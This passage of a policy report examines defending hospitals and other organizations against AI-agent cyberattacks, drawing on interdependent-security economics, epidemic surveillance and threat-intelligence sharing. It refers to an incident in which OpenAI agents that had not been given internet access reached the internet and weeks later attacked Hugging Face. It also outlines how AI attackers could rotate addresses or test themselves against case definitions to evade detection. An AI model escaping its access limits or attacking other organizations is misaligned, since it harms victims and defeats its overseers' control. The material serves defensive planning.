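| A does not invest | A 200, B 380 | A 360, B 360 |

If B invests in protection, A does too, because protection costs 180 and A's expected loss without it is 200. If B doesn't invest, neither does A. Investing would cost A 180 and still leave an expected loss of 200 through B, for a total of 380. Not investing has an expected cost of 360, which is 200 from A's own risk plus 160 through B, since B's risk adds to A's losses only in the 80 percent of cases where A hasn't already suffered the loss.

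If its partner invests, a hospital will invest too as long as the cost, c, is below pL. If its partner doesn't, the limit drops to pL(1 − q), because investing prevents less expected loss when the partner may cause the loss anyway. Here the limits are 200 and 160. Since c is 180, between the two limits, there are two equilibria: both hospitals invest or neither does. Each hospital's expected cost is twice as high when neither invests as when both do.

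Here each hospital will invest once it knows that the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would do better by skimping whatever the other did. A subsidy of slightly more than 20 to hospital A makes it invest whatever B does, and B then invests without a subsidy. Together they save 360.

The more hospitals share a network, the less any one of them gains from being the first to protect itself. Kunreuther and Heal contrast a bomb, which can destroy only one plane, with a computer virus, which can infect every machine it reaches. With the same values of p, q and L and ten unprotected airlines, screening is worthwhile for any one airline if it costs less than about 163. For ten unprotected hospitals on a network, the limit on the cost of protection is about 27, because each hospital's nine neighbors can all pass on the infection. As the network grows, the limit approaches zero. *Agentic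 AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the same mechanism to explain why firms running AI agents in finance would spend too little on security.

### Tipping

Persuading some hospitals can be enough to tip the rest into investing, though. Suppose protection costs 100 on the ten-hospital network. No hospital will invest alone, but if six invest, each of the other four faces only three unprotected neighbors. The most each will pay then rises to 200 × 0.8³, or about 102, so all four invest. At a cost of 50, three hospitals are enough to tip the other seven. Cheaper AI defenses could therefore lead some hospitals to invest on their own and also reduce the number needed to tip the rest.

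The best organizations to start with are the ones whose protection matters most to the others. Heal and Kunreuther prove this in *Supermodularity and Tipping* (2006) for the case where each party's decision affects all the others equally. In that case, the smallest group that can tip the rest into protecting themselves consists of the parties with the largest effects. In a regional health system, one such party might be a company that hosts patient records for all ten hospitals. Heal and Kunreuther had noted earlier, in *You Only Die Once* (2003), that working with a few key players may substitute for working with everybody.

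AI systems that make these decisions for hospitals might find the good equilibrium by themselves, but ten hospitals would be unwise to rely on that. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested whether copies of one language model could coordinate without communicating, knowing that they were playing with copies of themselves. In two-player games they often beat the Nash benchmark, especially when success meant choosing the same action. In team games they were much less reliable, and with three possible actions most models fell below the benchmark.

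Defenders could agree on taxes and rewards to encourage investment in security, but Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) prove in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* that no such scheme can, in every security game, produce the ideal level of investment, leave everyone free to stay out and also pay for itself. A hospital that stays out still benefits from its neighbors' better security, so it won't pay much to join. The scheme may therefore need outside money or compulsory membership.

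Tipping also doesn't work for every kind of defense. Using a general model, Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security* (2004) finds tipping where protection is partial and each new investor makes investing more worthwhile for the others, as with baggage screening. Fully effective vaccines and research whose results others can use have the opposite effect, because the more people invest in them, the less the next person needs to. Watching for attacks on everyone's behalf is closer to research. Four hospitals may secure their machines after six others do, but they have less reason to watch for attacks if those six already do so and share every warning.

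## Recognizing one attack from scattered signs: lessons from epidemic surveillance

A doctor who treats one case of food poisoning usually can't tell whether the cause was a dirty kitchen knife or a factory that supplies half the country. If it was the factory, other doctors are treating cases too, but none of them sees anything unusual. Public health agencies deal with this through surveillance networks, which continuously gather reports of illness to detect outbreaks early. Hospitals facing the same computer attacker have a similar problem.

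An outbreak investigation needs a case definition, a rule for who counts as a case. For a Salmonella outbreak, it might include anyone in seven specific states who fell ill after May 1 with one particular strain. Doctors and laboratories report the patients who fit, and a laboratory identifies each patient's strain, a step called typing. Epidemiologists then compare the number of matching cases with a baseline, the number they would expect at that time and place. If the number clearly exceeds the baseline, they ask the patients what they ate and test the likely foods.

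*Detecting Outbreaks with Whole Genome Sequencing*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes a 2018 investigation of 149 cases of one type of Salmonella in seven states. Some patients had eaten at one of two restaurants in different states, which would normally suggest a separate food-handling problem at each. But the bacteria's DNA showed that both groups belonged to one larger outbreak, which included people who had been to neither restaurant. Other evidence pointed to eggs. Laboratories found the same strain in the eggs, and a nationwide recall followed.

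### Matching fingerprints across laboratories

In the United States, a network called PulseNet has made such matches since 1996. In *PulseNet*, Ribot, Freeman and colleagues (2019) describe how a state laboratory reads a genetic fingerprint from bacteria grown from a patient's sample and adds it to a national database that every member can search. The network does this for more than 75,000 samples a year. A laboratory in Ohio can therefore discover that its unfamiliar strain has also turned up in Texas, even if neither state has enough cases to worry about. All the laboratories use the same method so that their fingerprints can be compared.

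PulseNet costs $10–15 million a year, and Ribot and colleagues cite an estimate that it prevents 270,000 illnesses and saves more than $500 million annually. Before PulseNet, identifying an outbreak could take up to 39 days, and it now takes about 16, according to CDC's *About Whole Genome Sequencing*. Because the 39 days was a slow case and the 16 is typical, the usual gain is probably less than 23 days.

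Laboratories made the original fingerprint by cutting up the DNA to produce a pattern of bands. They now read the whole genome, which distinguishes strains much more finely. In Canada, the change raised the number of detected outbreaks of one common Salmonella type from fewer than 20 a year to more than 100, according to *Economic evaluation of whole genome sequencing for pathogen identification and surveillance*. For Listeria, a rarer and more dangerous infection, the number fell because the old method had grouped unrelated cases together, and investigators had spent time on outbreaks that didn't exist.

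Finer fingerprints can also take longer to produce and make sources harder to confirm. *Prospective Salmonella Enteritidis surveillance and outbreak detection using whole genome sequencing* (Rounds, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that sequencing in Minnesota took a median of 12 days, compared with 1 day for the older method. Sequencing produced more than twice as many clusters of matching cases, but the median cluster had two patients instead of four, which left investigators with very few meals to compare. They confirmed a source for 32 percent of the sequencing clusters, compared with 46 percent under the older method.

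Changing the shared method was also slow. PulseNet first tried sequencing in the Haitian cholera outbreak of 2010 and took another eight years to introduce it for all the major foodborne bacteria. Its members had to agree on software, buy machines, train staff and check that different laboratories got the same results.

### What pooling adds

Besides matching, defenders can combine evidence by adding up counts. Suppose each of 25 hospitals normally has about 100 failed logins a night, with a standard deviation of 10, so roughly two nights in three fall between 90 and 110. One night an attacker tries ten stolen passwords at each hospital, raising each count from 100 to 110. Even without an attack, a hospital has a count that high about one night in six. If each hospital's alarm goes off at three standard deviations above the mean, or 130 failed logins, none of the alarms go off.

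Together, the hospitals have counted 2,750 failed logins instead of 2,500. When independent counts are added up, their random ups and downs partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of hospitals. Here it is 10 × √25 = 50. The extra 250 logins are therefore five standard deviations above normal, which would happen by chance about once in 3.5 million nights. (If the hospitals' ordinary ups and downs had a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because staff all have to change their passwords on the same day, the five would drop to 2.7.)

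Pooling can also hide an attack. If the attacker makes 50 extra attempts at one hospital and none at the others, that hospital's count is five standard deviations above normal, but the total is only one standard deviation above normal. The hospitals therefore need alarms on their individual counts as well as on the total.

Van Walle, Björkman and colleagues (2018), in *Retrospective validation of whole genome sequencing-enhanced surveillance of listeriosis in Europe*, measured what countries would have gained by pooling their data. They analyzed the genomes of Listeria collected from 2,726 patients in 27 European countries between 2010 and 2015. For each cluster that crossed a border, they compared when a single country first had two matching cases with when Europe as a whole did. For clusters of more than five patients, the pooled data would have revealed the match 75 to 154 days earlier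 on average, depending on how strictly they defined a match. About 40 other clusters consisted of two patients in different countries, so no country could have found them alone.

These gains are theoretical, because they assume that laboratories sequence every sample promptly and that someone takes notice of two matching cases. On the other hand, the study had genomes for only about a quarter of reported patients, and a complete database would contain more matches. The EU launched a joint system for sequences from people, food and animals in 2022, and *The European Union One Health 2024 Zoonoses Report* credits it with earlier detection of outbreaks in several countries.

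Someone also has to decide how similar two samples must be to count as a match. Van Walle and colleagues counted how many of about 1,700 genes differed between two samples. Allowing up to seven differences caught more than 95 percent of the patients in 19 known outbreaks. But between a third and two fifths of the patients grouped with those outbreaks were not on the original investigators' lists. Some were probably unrelated, and some may have been outbreak cases the investigators missed. Van Walle and colleagues suggest a limit of four differences for stronger evidence, and a looser limit for cases that are only probable.

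### Finding an outbreak before it has a name

A laboratory can compare only the samples it receives, and a new disease may not match anything on file. Event-based surveillance instead collects reports of unusual events, such as a local newspaper story about a hospital ward full of patients with unexplained pneumonia. ProMED, an email service founded in 1994, circulates such reports from news media, doctors and other readers after specialists review them.

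The World Health Organization (WHO) leads a larger system called EIOS, which scans large amounts of public information for possible threats, according to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*. EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security* reports that more than 110 countries and about 30 organizations use it. A new version with AI functions and a multilingual interface officially launched in October 2025, according to the EIOS newsletter. There is less evidence of how much earlier the system finds outbreaks. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, found that the numbers of new users and monitored sources in the region grew significantly between 2019 and 2023, but those figures don't show whether outbreaks were found sooner.

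News reports can be wrong, so WHO has to check them with the country concerned. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, a treaty that binds 196 countries, gives that country 24 hours to reply and provide whatever information it has.

Countries must also report events they find themselves. National authorities must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, and they must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. An urgent report should therefore reach WHO within three days of reaching national authorities.

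Any unusual or unexpected case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, or SARS requires notification. For any other event, officials ask four questions. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the event requires notification.

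Countries can answer all four questions without a diagnosis. The latest amendments make this more explicit by requiring countries to apply the questions to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations* overview, the amended text has been current since September 19, 2025, and applies to 182 of the 196 countries.

A similar test might have helped in the Hugging Face case. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents that hadn't been given internet access were reaching the internet. This was unexpected and could have spread to other organizations, which makes two yes answers. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the problem about six weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face, even without knowing what they would do.

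The 24-hour limit for notification starts only after officials finish their assessment. It doesn't cover the weeks when patients stay at home or doctors treat them for the wrong disease. Governments that fear trade and travel bans also have a reason to assess slowly.

### Seven days, one day, seven days

Under the 7-1-7 target, health workers should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence and notify the responsible authority within 1 day of detection. Authorities then have another 7 days to complete seven early actions, such as sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and warning the public. For a disease that isn't normally present, emergence means the day the first known patient felt ill, so officials can usually work out the date only afterwards.

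*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applies the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* covers 134 later events in Liberia. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,435 events in Thailand, of which 827 had complete dates.

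| Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Response in time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–22 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Liberia, 2024–25 | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| Thailand, 2024–25 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

Thailand completed each step on time in at least 73 percent of events, but completed all three on time in only half. This is about what we would expect if the steps were independent, since 0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83 is 0.52. The differences between rows are harder to interpret. Officials in the five-country study chose events that represented their main risks and had usable records, so the 27 percent may not be typical of those countries.

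Delays often had ordinary causes. Of the 41 obstacles to detection that Bochner and colleagues recorded, 12 were cases of health workers not knowing or suspecting the disease, while only 4 were slow laboratory confirmation. In a Thai camp, officials learned late about an outbreak of diarrhea because aid workers had been using the wrong channel to contact the local health staff. Across five more recent studies, the most common problem was patients waiting too long to seek care, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026).

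Unfamiliar diseases take longer to deal with. In Zambia, 60 percent of cholera outbreaks met the full target, compared with 33 percent for mpox and unfamiliar hazards. Slides by Lamorde (2023) show that when a rare form of Ebola appeared in Uganda in August 2022, detection took about six weeks. Notification followed the same day, and the early response took nine more days.

Six weeks can matter a great deal. If cases double every 3 days, a 12-day delay allows four doublings, a 16-fold increase that turns an outbreak of 10 people into one of 160. Even a country that just meets the 7-1-7 target takes 15 days in total, which allows five doublings, or 32 times as many cases. A fast outbreak can therefore outgrow a response that meets the target, though many diseases spread more slowly and early precautions can slow them further.

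The response to the West African Ebola epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people, was delayed twice. The first known patient, a small boy in Guinea, fell ill in December 2013. Health workers mistook the disease for other illnesses, and laboratories did not identify Ebola until March 2014. Even then, as Watakulsin and colleagues note, a coordinated response didn't start immediately. WHO declared an international emergency on August 8, more than four months after the diagnosis.

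Informal channels picked up COVID-19 quickly. Doctors in Wuhan reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia in the last days of December 2019. Notices from the city's health authority leaked on December 30, ProMED circulated a report that night, and WHO had picked up the news by December 31. WHO asked China for information on January 1 and got a reply on January 3, although the Regulations allow only one day. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm until January 20 that the virus was spreading between people, which was the most important fact for controlling it. If cases were doubling every 3 days, they would have multiplied about a hundredfold between December 31 and that announcement.

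### A case definition for AI agents

To recognize an AI-run attack in the same way, defenders would first need a case definition. After the July intrusion, for example, a confirmed case might have been any organization where an automated client had used the same storage account as the agents. A probable case might have been one where automated clients had used stolen credentials to collect more of them, but without a match to that account. A definition that requires a particular internet address will miss the attack once the address changes, and one as broad as "automated clients behaving oddly" would include too much unrelated activity.

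The fingerprint is harder to get right. Listeria's genome changes by only about one letter a year, so samples taken several years apart can still match. An attacker can change an address or rewrite a file in seconds, but a storage account full of stolen files or credentials that still work are harder to replace. Most of the matching indicators that OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually found were of this kind. The order of an attacker's actions may also last longer than any single file or address, though it's harder to compare exactly.

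Defenders also have to keep the evidence. Many clinics now use rapid tests that identify an infection without growing the bacteria. Patients get the right treatment sooner, but PulseNet may have no bacteria to fingerprint, and Ribot and colleagues warn that this could severely weaken the network. Repairing a computer can also destroy evidence, as when OpenAI's rebuild of its package server wiped the agents' message board.

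Health departments can set a baseline from years of past counts. Hospitals have far less history for AI agents, and their normal traffic keeps changing. If a hospital gives 500 employees AI assistants on a Monday, its automated requests will jump that day for a legitimate reason. Common patterns also need a higher threshold than rare ones. In Denmark, an alarm for three identical Listeria fingerprints within 14 weeks worked well for rare strains but produced too many clusters of common ones, according to *Molecular Typing and Epidemiology of Human Listeriosis Cases, Denmark, 2002–2012*. Similarly, three hospitals contacting the same large cloud provider is no cause for concern, but three contacting an address registered yesterday might be.

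### Ten thousand harmless-looking visitors

*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) tested whether a website could recognize a coordinated group of scouts when each one looked harmless. Each scout makes a few valid requests, and together they map the service. For example, if 10,000 visitors to a city website each look up three different ticket numbers, whoever controls them learns which of those 30,000 numbers belong to real tickets.

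The researchers built an artificial city website with tickets, permits and a diagnostic page, and sent it 3,666,300 requests in 440 runs. Each run had 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 visitors, who made three requests each. Seven types of run were attacks and four were harmless, including one with large batches of repetitive lookups. The detectors had data on requests, responses and timing, but not on which visitors were working together. Their training covered two of the seven attack types. In one of the five new types, the attackers paused between requests, and in another they made up only a fifth of the visitors.

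One detector compared the traffic with statistical models of harmless and hostile behavior. It caught all 80 runs of the familiar attacks and raised no false alarms in 160 harmless runs, but it caught just 3 percent of the 200 runs of new attacks.

A method called CUSUM did better on the new attacks. It gives each batch of traffic a suspicion score and keeps a running total that can't fall below zero, so a long series of slightly suspicious batches eventually sets off the alarm. This combines weak evidence over time, much as the 25 hospitals combined it across places. CUSUM caught 20.5 percent of the new attacks and 75 percent of the familiar ones, and it raised false alarms in 1.25 percent of harmless runs.

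A version that combined several kinds of score caught no attacks with 10 or 100 visitors, 31 percent with 1,000, and 86 percent with 10,000. At the largest size it raised no false alarms, and the published totals imply that it caught at least 40 of the 50 runs of new attacks. A very large group could therefore be recognizable even when its tactics were unfamiliar. Larger groups were not easier for every detector to catch, since plain CUSUM did worse with 1,000 visitors than with 100.

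An attacker could respond by spreading its agents across many websites. If 10,000 agents divide evenly among 100 websites, each website gets only 100, and the combined detector caught nothing at that size. The websites' operators might still find the group by pooling their traffic records, but Tavakkoli and colleagues tested only one website at a time.

They also tried measuring how the visitors divided the website among themselves, but this made detection worse. One of their detectors caught 28.9 percent of attacks without this measure and only 8.2 percent with it. This is surprising, because ordinary visitors don't deliberately avoid pages that strangers have already seen.

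Accuracy also has a limit that no better detector can overcome. If harmless and hostile traffic are equally likely, the best possible accuracy is ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of traffic. TV is 0 when they look identical and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.2, the best detector is right 60 percent of the time. At 0, it is right only half the time, so the website would have to ask visitors for more proof of who they are and what they need, or reveal less in its answers.

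The visitors in this experiment were simple scripts, and the laboratory gave the detectors the start and end times of each run. Capable AI agents could change their behavior in the middle of an attack, and traffic on a real website is continuous rather than divided into runs. The 3 percent figure is therefore more informative than the 100 percent figure, though we can't infer much from either about how a detector would perform on a real bank's website.

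### Adaptation and speed

An attacker that obtains a case definition can test its agents against it and adjust them until they no longer match before attacking again. Defenders could keep part of the definition secret, but they would then have to withhold it from some of the small hospitals and software projects that need it most, because each additional recipient could leak it.

Time limits designed for disease would also be far too long. A country has 24 hours to notify WHO after it finishes assessing an event. If the number of infected machines doubled every hour, one infected machine would become more than a million in 20 hours. People can write the definition and decide how many matches are enough, but software has to do the matching when agents are as fast as those of July.

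Computer defenders have one large advantage over epidemiologists. A Listeria patient may fall ill as long as 67 days after eating contaminated food, and then has to remember what they ate. A hospital that has kept its computer logs can search two months of them in minutes if someone tells it what to look for.

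## How information-sharing bodies pass on warnings

In the United States, hospitals often learn what to look for from an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). An ISAC collects warnings from its members, who usually work in one industry, and passes them on to the rest. The idea dates from 1998, when a directive by President Bill Clinton encouraged the private owners of critical infrastructure to set up such centers. Banks opened theirs in 1999, and hospitals, water utilities, electricity companies and software companies now have their own.

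### One warning from start to finish

Suppose the hospital whose appointment software was sending files to an unfamiliar address reports it. Its security team sends the ISAC the address, the time, a few sentences about what happened, and the hash of the program responsible. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, which lets others recognize an exact copy.

An analyst at the ISAC checks the report first, because the address might belong to a company that stores backups for many hospitals, and blocking it would then do more harm than the gang has done. The analyst looks up who registered the address and when, searches earlier reports for it, and perhaps asks a few other members whether they have seen it. The analyst also removes anything that would identify the hospital or its patients, such as a machine's name.

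The warning then needs a label that sets who may see it. Most sharing bodies use the Traffic Light Protocol. Red restricts a warning to the people who receive it directly. Amber lets them pass it on within their own organization and to clients who need it, and a stricter version of amber leaves out the clients. Green opens the warning to the wider community of defenders, and clear opens it to everyone. The labels depend on trust, because nothing technical stops someone from forwarding a red message. The hospital may be willing to explain exactly how the gang got in if the warning is marked amber, but then a bank with the same intruder won't hear about it. Marking the warning clear would let the bank see it, but the gang could see it too.

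Next, the analyst puts the warning into STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format that security software can read. A STIX indicator contains a pattern to look for, such as any connection to the gang's address. It also gives the time from which the pattern is valid and can include an expiry date. Separate, linked entries can describe the program, the gang and its methods. The ISAC puts the new entries on a server that uses TAXII, a companion standard for delivering them. Each member's software connects to the server at regular intervals and downloads any entries it doesn't have yet.

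The other hospitals can use the indicator to block the address or to search their logs for past contact with it. A mistaken search wastes a little computing time, but a mistaken block might cut a ward off from its laboratory results, so it makes sense to automate the searches first and be more careful with the blocks.

Delivery is the fastest step. Suppose the first hospital takes 6 hours to get permission to report, the analyst takes 2 hours, the members' software checks for new warnings every half hour, and a typical member approves new blocks the next morning, 10 hours later. The average delay is about 18 hours, of which delivery takes 15 minutes. An AI system that did the analyst's work in 5 minutes would save almost 2 hours, but the 16 hours spent waiting for people to approve the report and the blocks would remain.

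Health-ISAC, the information-sharing body for hospitals, has been looking into whether AI can distribute alerts faster and help compile its daily reports from public sources. But Health-ISAC's *ISACs confront AI's promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing* reports that representatives of three industries said any such use must preserve members' trust. If an ISAC sends one confident but wrong alert about a backup company, its members may be slower to act on the next.

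### ISACs, MISP and the government's feed

A sector ISAC works well when attackers specialize in one industry, because its analysts know that industry's systems. Analysts at a health ISAC, for example, know which software hospitals run and which machines hospitals can't switch off. Attackers often target several industries, so ISACs also exchange warnings with each other through a national council.

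MISP, an open-source sharing platform that began in the Belgian military in 2011, has no central body. Each organization or community runs its own server and decides which other servers to exchange reports with and how widely each report may be shared. The software also automatically links reports that contain the same value, such as a server name. OpenAI and Hugging Face made this match by luck. If each company had entered the name of OpenAI's package server in a report on connected MISP servers, the software could have linked the two reports without anyone asking for credentials to be cancelled. Someone at each company would still have had to decide that the name was worth entering.

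The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, has run a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) since 2016. Companies, federal agencies and ISACs can connect to it, and an indicator from one participant can reach all the others within minutes. CISA removes personal information and normally hides who sent the indicator, but it favors speed and volume over checking accuracy. Recipients have to judge each indicator for themselves, and a false one planted by an attacker could spread as quickly as a real one.

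### Few contributors and little overlap

The DHS inspector general, who audits CISA, reported in 2024 that AIS had shrunk from about 300 participants in 2020 to about 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 percent over the same period. Much of the drop occurred because one large contributor, a federal agency, stopped sharing over security concerns. In 2025, the inspector general found that the volume had recovered to more than 10 million indicators in 2024, but that the program still relied on a small number of contributors.

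These swings make the totals a poor measure of how well defenders cooperate, since one organization can change them almost by itself. The totals also don't show how useful the indicators were. In earlier audits, the inspector general found that many came with too little context for recipients to act on. A hospital can't tell from an address alone whether the threat is ransomware or a nuisance advertisement, or whether it applies to software the hospital uses. The Internet Governance Project (2026) describes AIS as chronically underperforming and argues that such government-run clearinghouses fail to deliver timely information that defenders can use. It opposes expanding the government's role in AI, so it isn't neutral, but the audits support its complaint about usefulness.

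Researchers have measured commercial and public threat feeds, which are lists of indicators that anyone can buy or download, in more detail. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading paid services and found almost no indicators in common. Even for 22 attacker groups that both services tracked, the average overlap was between 2.5 and 4 percent. When an indicator appeared in both, the slower service listed it a month later on average.

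A method from ecology helps to interpret this overlap. If ecologists mark some of the fish in a lake and 4 percent of a later catch is marked, they have probably marked about 4 percent of all the fish. Similarly, if 4 percent of one service's indicators for a gang also appear on the other's list, that list probably covers about 4 percent of the gang's addresses and files. A hospital would need 17 independent feeds with that coverage to receive half of the gang's addresses and files.

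The estimate assumes that both services sample the same set of attacks at random. In reality they have different customers in different countries, so each may know of much more than 4 percent of the attacks on its own customers. Low overlap is still a reason not to rely on a single feed. It is also a reason to share, since combining nearly identical lists would add very little.

Pooling public lists doesn't necessarily produce good coverage, though. In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues compared dozens of feeds and found that all the address feeds together listed less than 2 percent of the machines the team had observed scanning the internet for targets. Many of those scanners were probably harmless or unimportant, so a hospital isn't missing 98 percent of the dangerous ones. But it's a mistake to assume that an address is safe because it isn't on any list.

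Warnings in threat feeds also often arrive late. Griffioen, Booij and Doerr (2020), in *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds*, followed 17 public feeds for 14 months and 7 more for 7 months. They found that most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before a feed listed them, and that blocking every listed address could cut off many innocent services because one address can host thousands of websites.

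Checking warnings before passing them on can defeat the purpose of sharing them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition had more than 4,000 volunteer members, who submitted suspicious websites for a free public blocklist. To avoid false alarms, the coalition usually listed a website only if enough security products had already flagged it as malicious. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) found in *Helping Hands* that many of the volunteers' submissions never made it onto the list, which consisted mostly of threats the industry already knew about.

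However, the small part of the list that really concerned Covid-19 had a higher share of new warnings. Existing defenses had already identified only 25 percent of those websites when the coalition listed them, compared with 58 percent for the whole list. A filter based on whether others have already recognized a threat will tend to reject the newest warnings. An ISAC analyst can judge those warnings better by phoning two members and looking at the evidence, but can't do this for a million indicators.

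Security teams may not mind these gaps as much as researchers do. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who paid for feeds, and found they cared less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time. A team with two analysts can investigate perhaps 20 alerts a day, so it may sensibly prefer a short list with good explanations to a long one. If AI investigates the alerts instead, longer lists become more useful.

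### When indicators expire

An indicator can prevent attacks only while the attacker keeps using it. If a gang uses each address for time T and a warning takes time d to reach other defenders and take effect, the warning protects them for a fraction 1 − d/T of the time the address is in use, or not at all if d is longer than T. For d, the table uses the 20 days that public feeds often take, the 18 hours from the hospital example, and the 15 minutes that automatic delivery alone takes.

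| The attacker changes its address every | Share covered after 20 days' delay | After 18 hours' delay | After 15 minutes' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 24 hours | 0% | 25% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 75% |

A human gang may keep an address for weeks because setting up a new one takes work. An AI attacker can rent servers, rewrite its programs and test them by itself, so it might change its address every hour. Changing a single character in a file changes its hash. In the extreme case, the attacker uses a new address and a new file for every victim, so a warning about either won't protect the next victim, however quickly it travels.

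Expired indicators are still useful for searching old logs. If the gang used an address on Tuesday and dropped it on Wednesday, a hospital that gets the warning on Friday can still find out that it was breached on Tuesday. A sensible system would stop blocking the address after a few days, because the cloud provider may give it to a pharmacy the following week, but would keep searching for it in records from when the attacker used it.

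In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco published the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks indicators of an attack by how much trouble it causes the attacker when defenders act on them. File hashes are at the bottom, followed by internet addresses and website names, all of which attackers can replace with little effort. Attackers' tools are near the top because they take longer to build, and their methods are at the top. AI probably makes the lower indicators even easier to replace, and many tools as well. Methods should last longer because they depend on what the attacker wants. A gang that steals patient records has to get in, find the records, collect them and send them out, whatever programs it uses.

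Defenders can share descriptions of such methods. MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains a catalog called ATT&CK that gives each known technique a name and a number, so two hospitals can tell whether they are describing the same one. A useful description of the gang's method might be that the appointment program starts reading files it has never used, compresses them, and uses an administrator's credentials on a second machine within ten minutes.

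A firewall can block an address, but it can't do much with that sentence. Each hospital has to turn it into a search of its own logs. One hospital records every file that a program opens, another records only logins, and a third deletes its logs after a week. Backup programs also read unfamiliar files and compress them at three in the morning, so a rule that catches the gang may also raise a false alarm every night, and someone has to adjust it for each hospital.

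An open format called Sigma already helps with part of this by letting analysts write a rule once and convert it for different log systems. Language models could go further by reading the description, writing a search for a particular hospital's logs, testing it on last month's records and correcting it if it mistakenly flags the backups. This may be a better use of defensive AI than delivering addresses faster, since it would automate the kind of warning that takes an attacker longest to evade. It would still depend on the hospital having kept the right logs.

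The standard formats also need new terms for attacks on AI systems themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending ATT&CK, STIX and TAXII to cover attacks on models' trained parameters, their training and the servers that run them. It advises against a separate vocabulary, which makes sense because an intruder might use ordinary stolen credentials to reach an AI company's training data.

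### The AI-ISAC

In January 2025, CISA and its industry partners published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the agency works with companies. The playbook grew out of two exercises in 2024 in which government and company staff practiced responding to AI incidents. It explains how companies can voluntarily use existing channels to report attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, lists the details a report should contain, and describes how CISA will check and pass on the information.

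Those channels soon weakened. DHS ended its formal framework for working with infrastructure companies in the spring of 2025 and did not have a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, until July 1, 2026, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). In a May 2026 letter to the department, posted by Senate Democrats (2026), the Democratic leader in the Senate complained that it had no effective plan for coordinating the response to AI models that can find and exploit flaws.

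The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had proposed a more ambitious solution, an ISAC for AI that would share information about AI security threats across all infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive points out that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. It would probably help AI companies warn each other and brief the government, which could then alert hospitals and banks.

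On February 3, 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said the plan for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC) was still "a pre-decisional memo" with several options and no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened, about 16 months after it was proposed.

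In the meantime, the government launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI, on July 14, six weeks after President Trump signed the order for it (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). GOLD EAGLE collects flaws that attackers could exploit, while the AI-ISAC would also pass on warnings about attacks already under way, which a hospital with an intruder in its network would need.

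In October, Trump announced an AI security task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA, which already runs AIS and the collaborative behind the playbook, was missing from the public discussion of the task force. Experts worried that the task force could struggle without the agency, according to a later article (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

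On November 12 the AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). It adopted no rule. The 2015 law that protects companies from some legal claims over sharing information expires on December 11.

### Whether AI needs its own ISAC

The IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, thinks the government should share AI threat information through existing ISACs instead of a new one. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing or malicious software. Existing ISACs look at all the threats to their members together, already discuss AI-enabled attacks, and have trusted ways to receive sensitive information from the government. If officials know about an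 AI threat, nothing prevents them from sharing it today. The IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in avoiding a competitor, but its argument is strong from a hospital's point of view. A convincing fraudulent email does the same damage whether a person or a model wrote it, and a separate AI ISAC would give the hospital one more feed to read and perhaps one more fee to pay.

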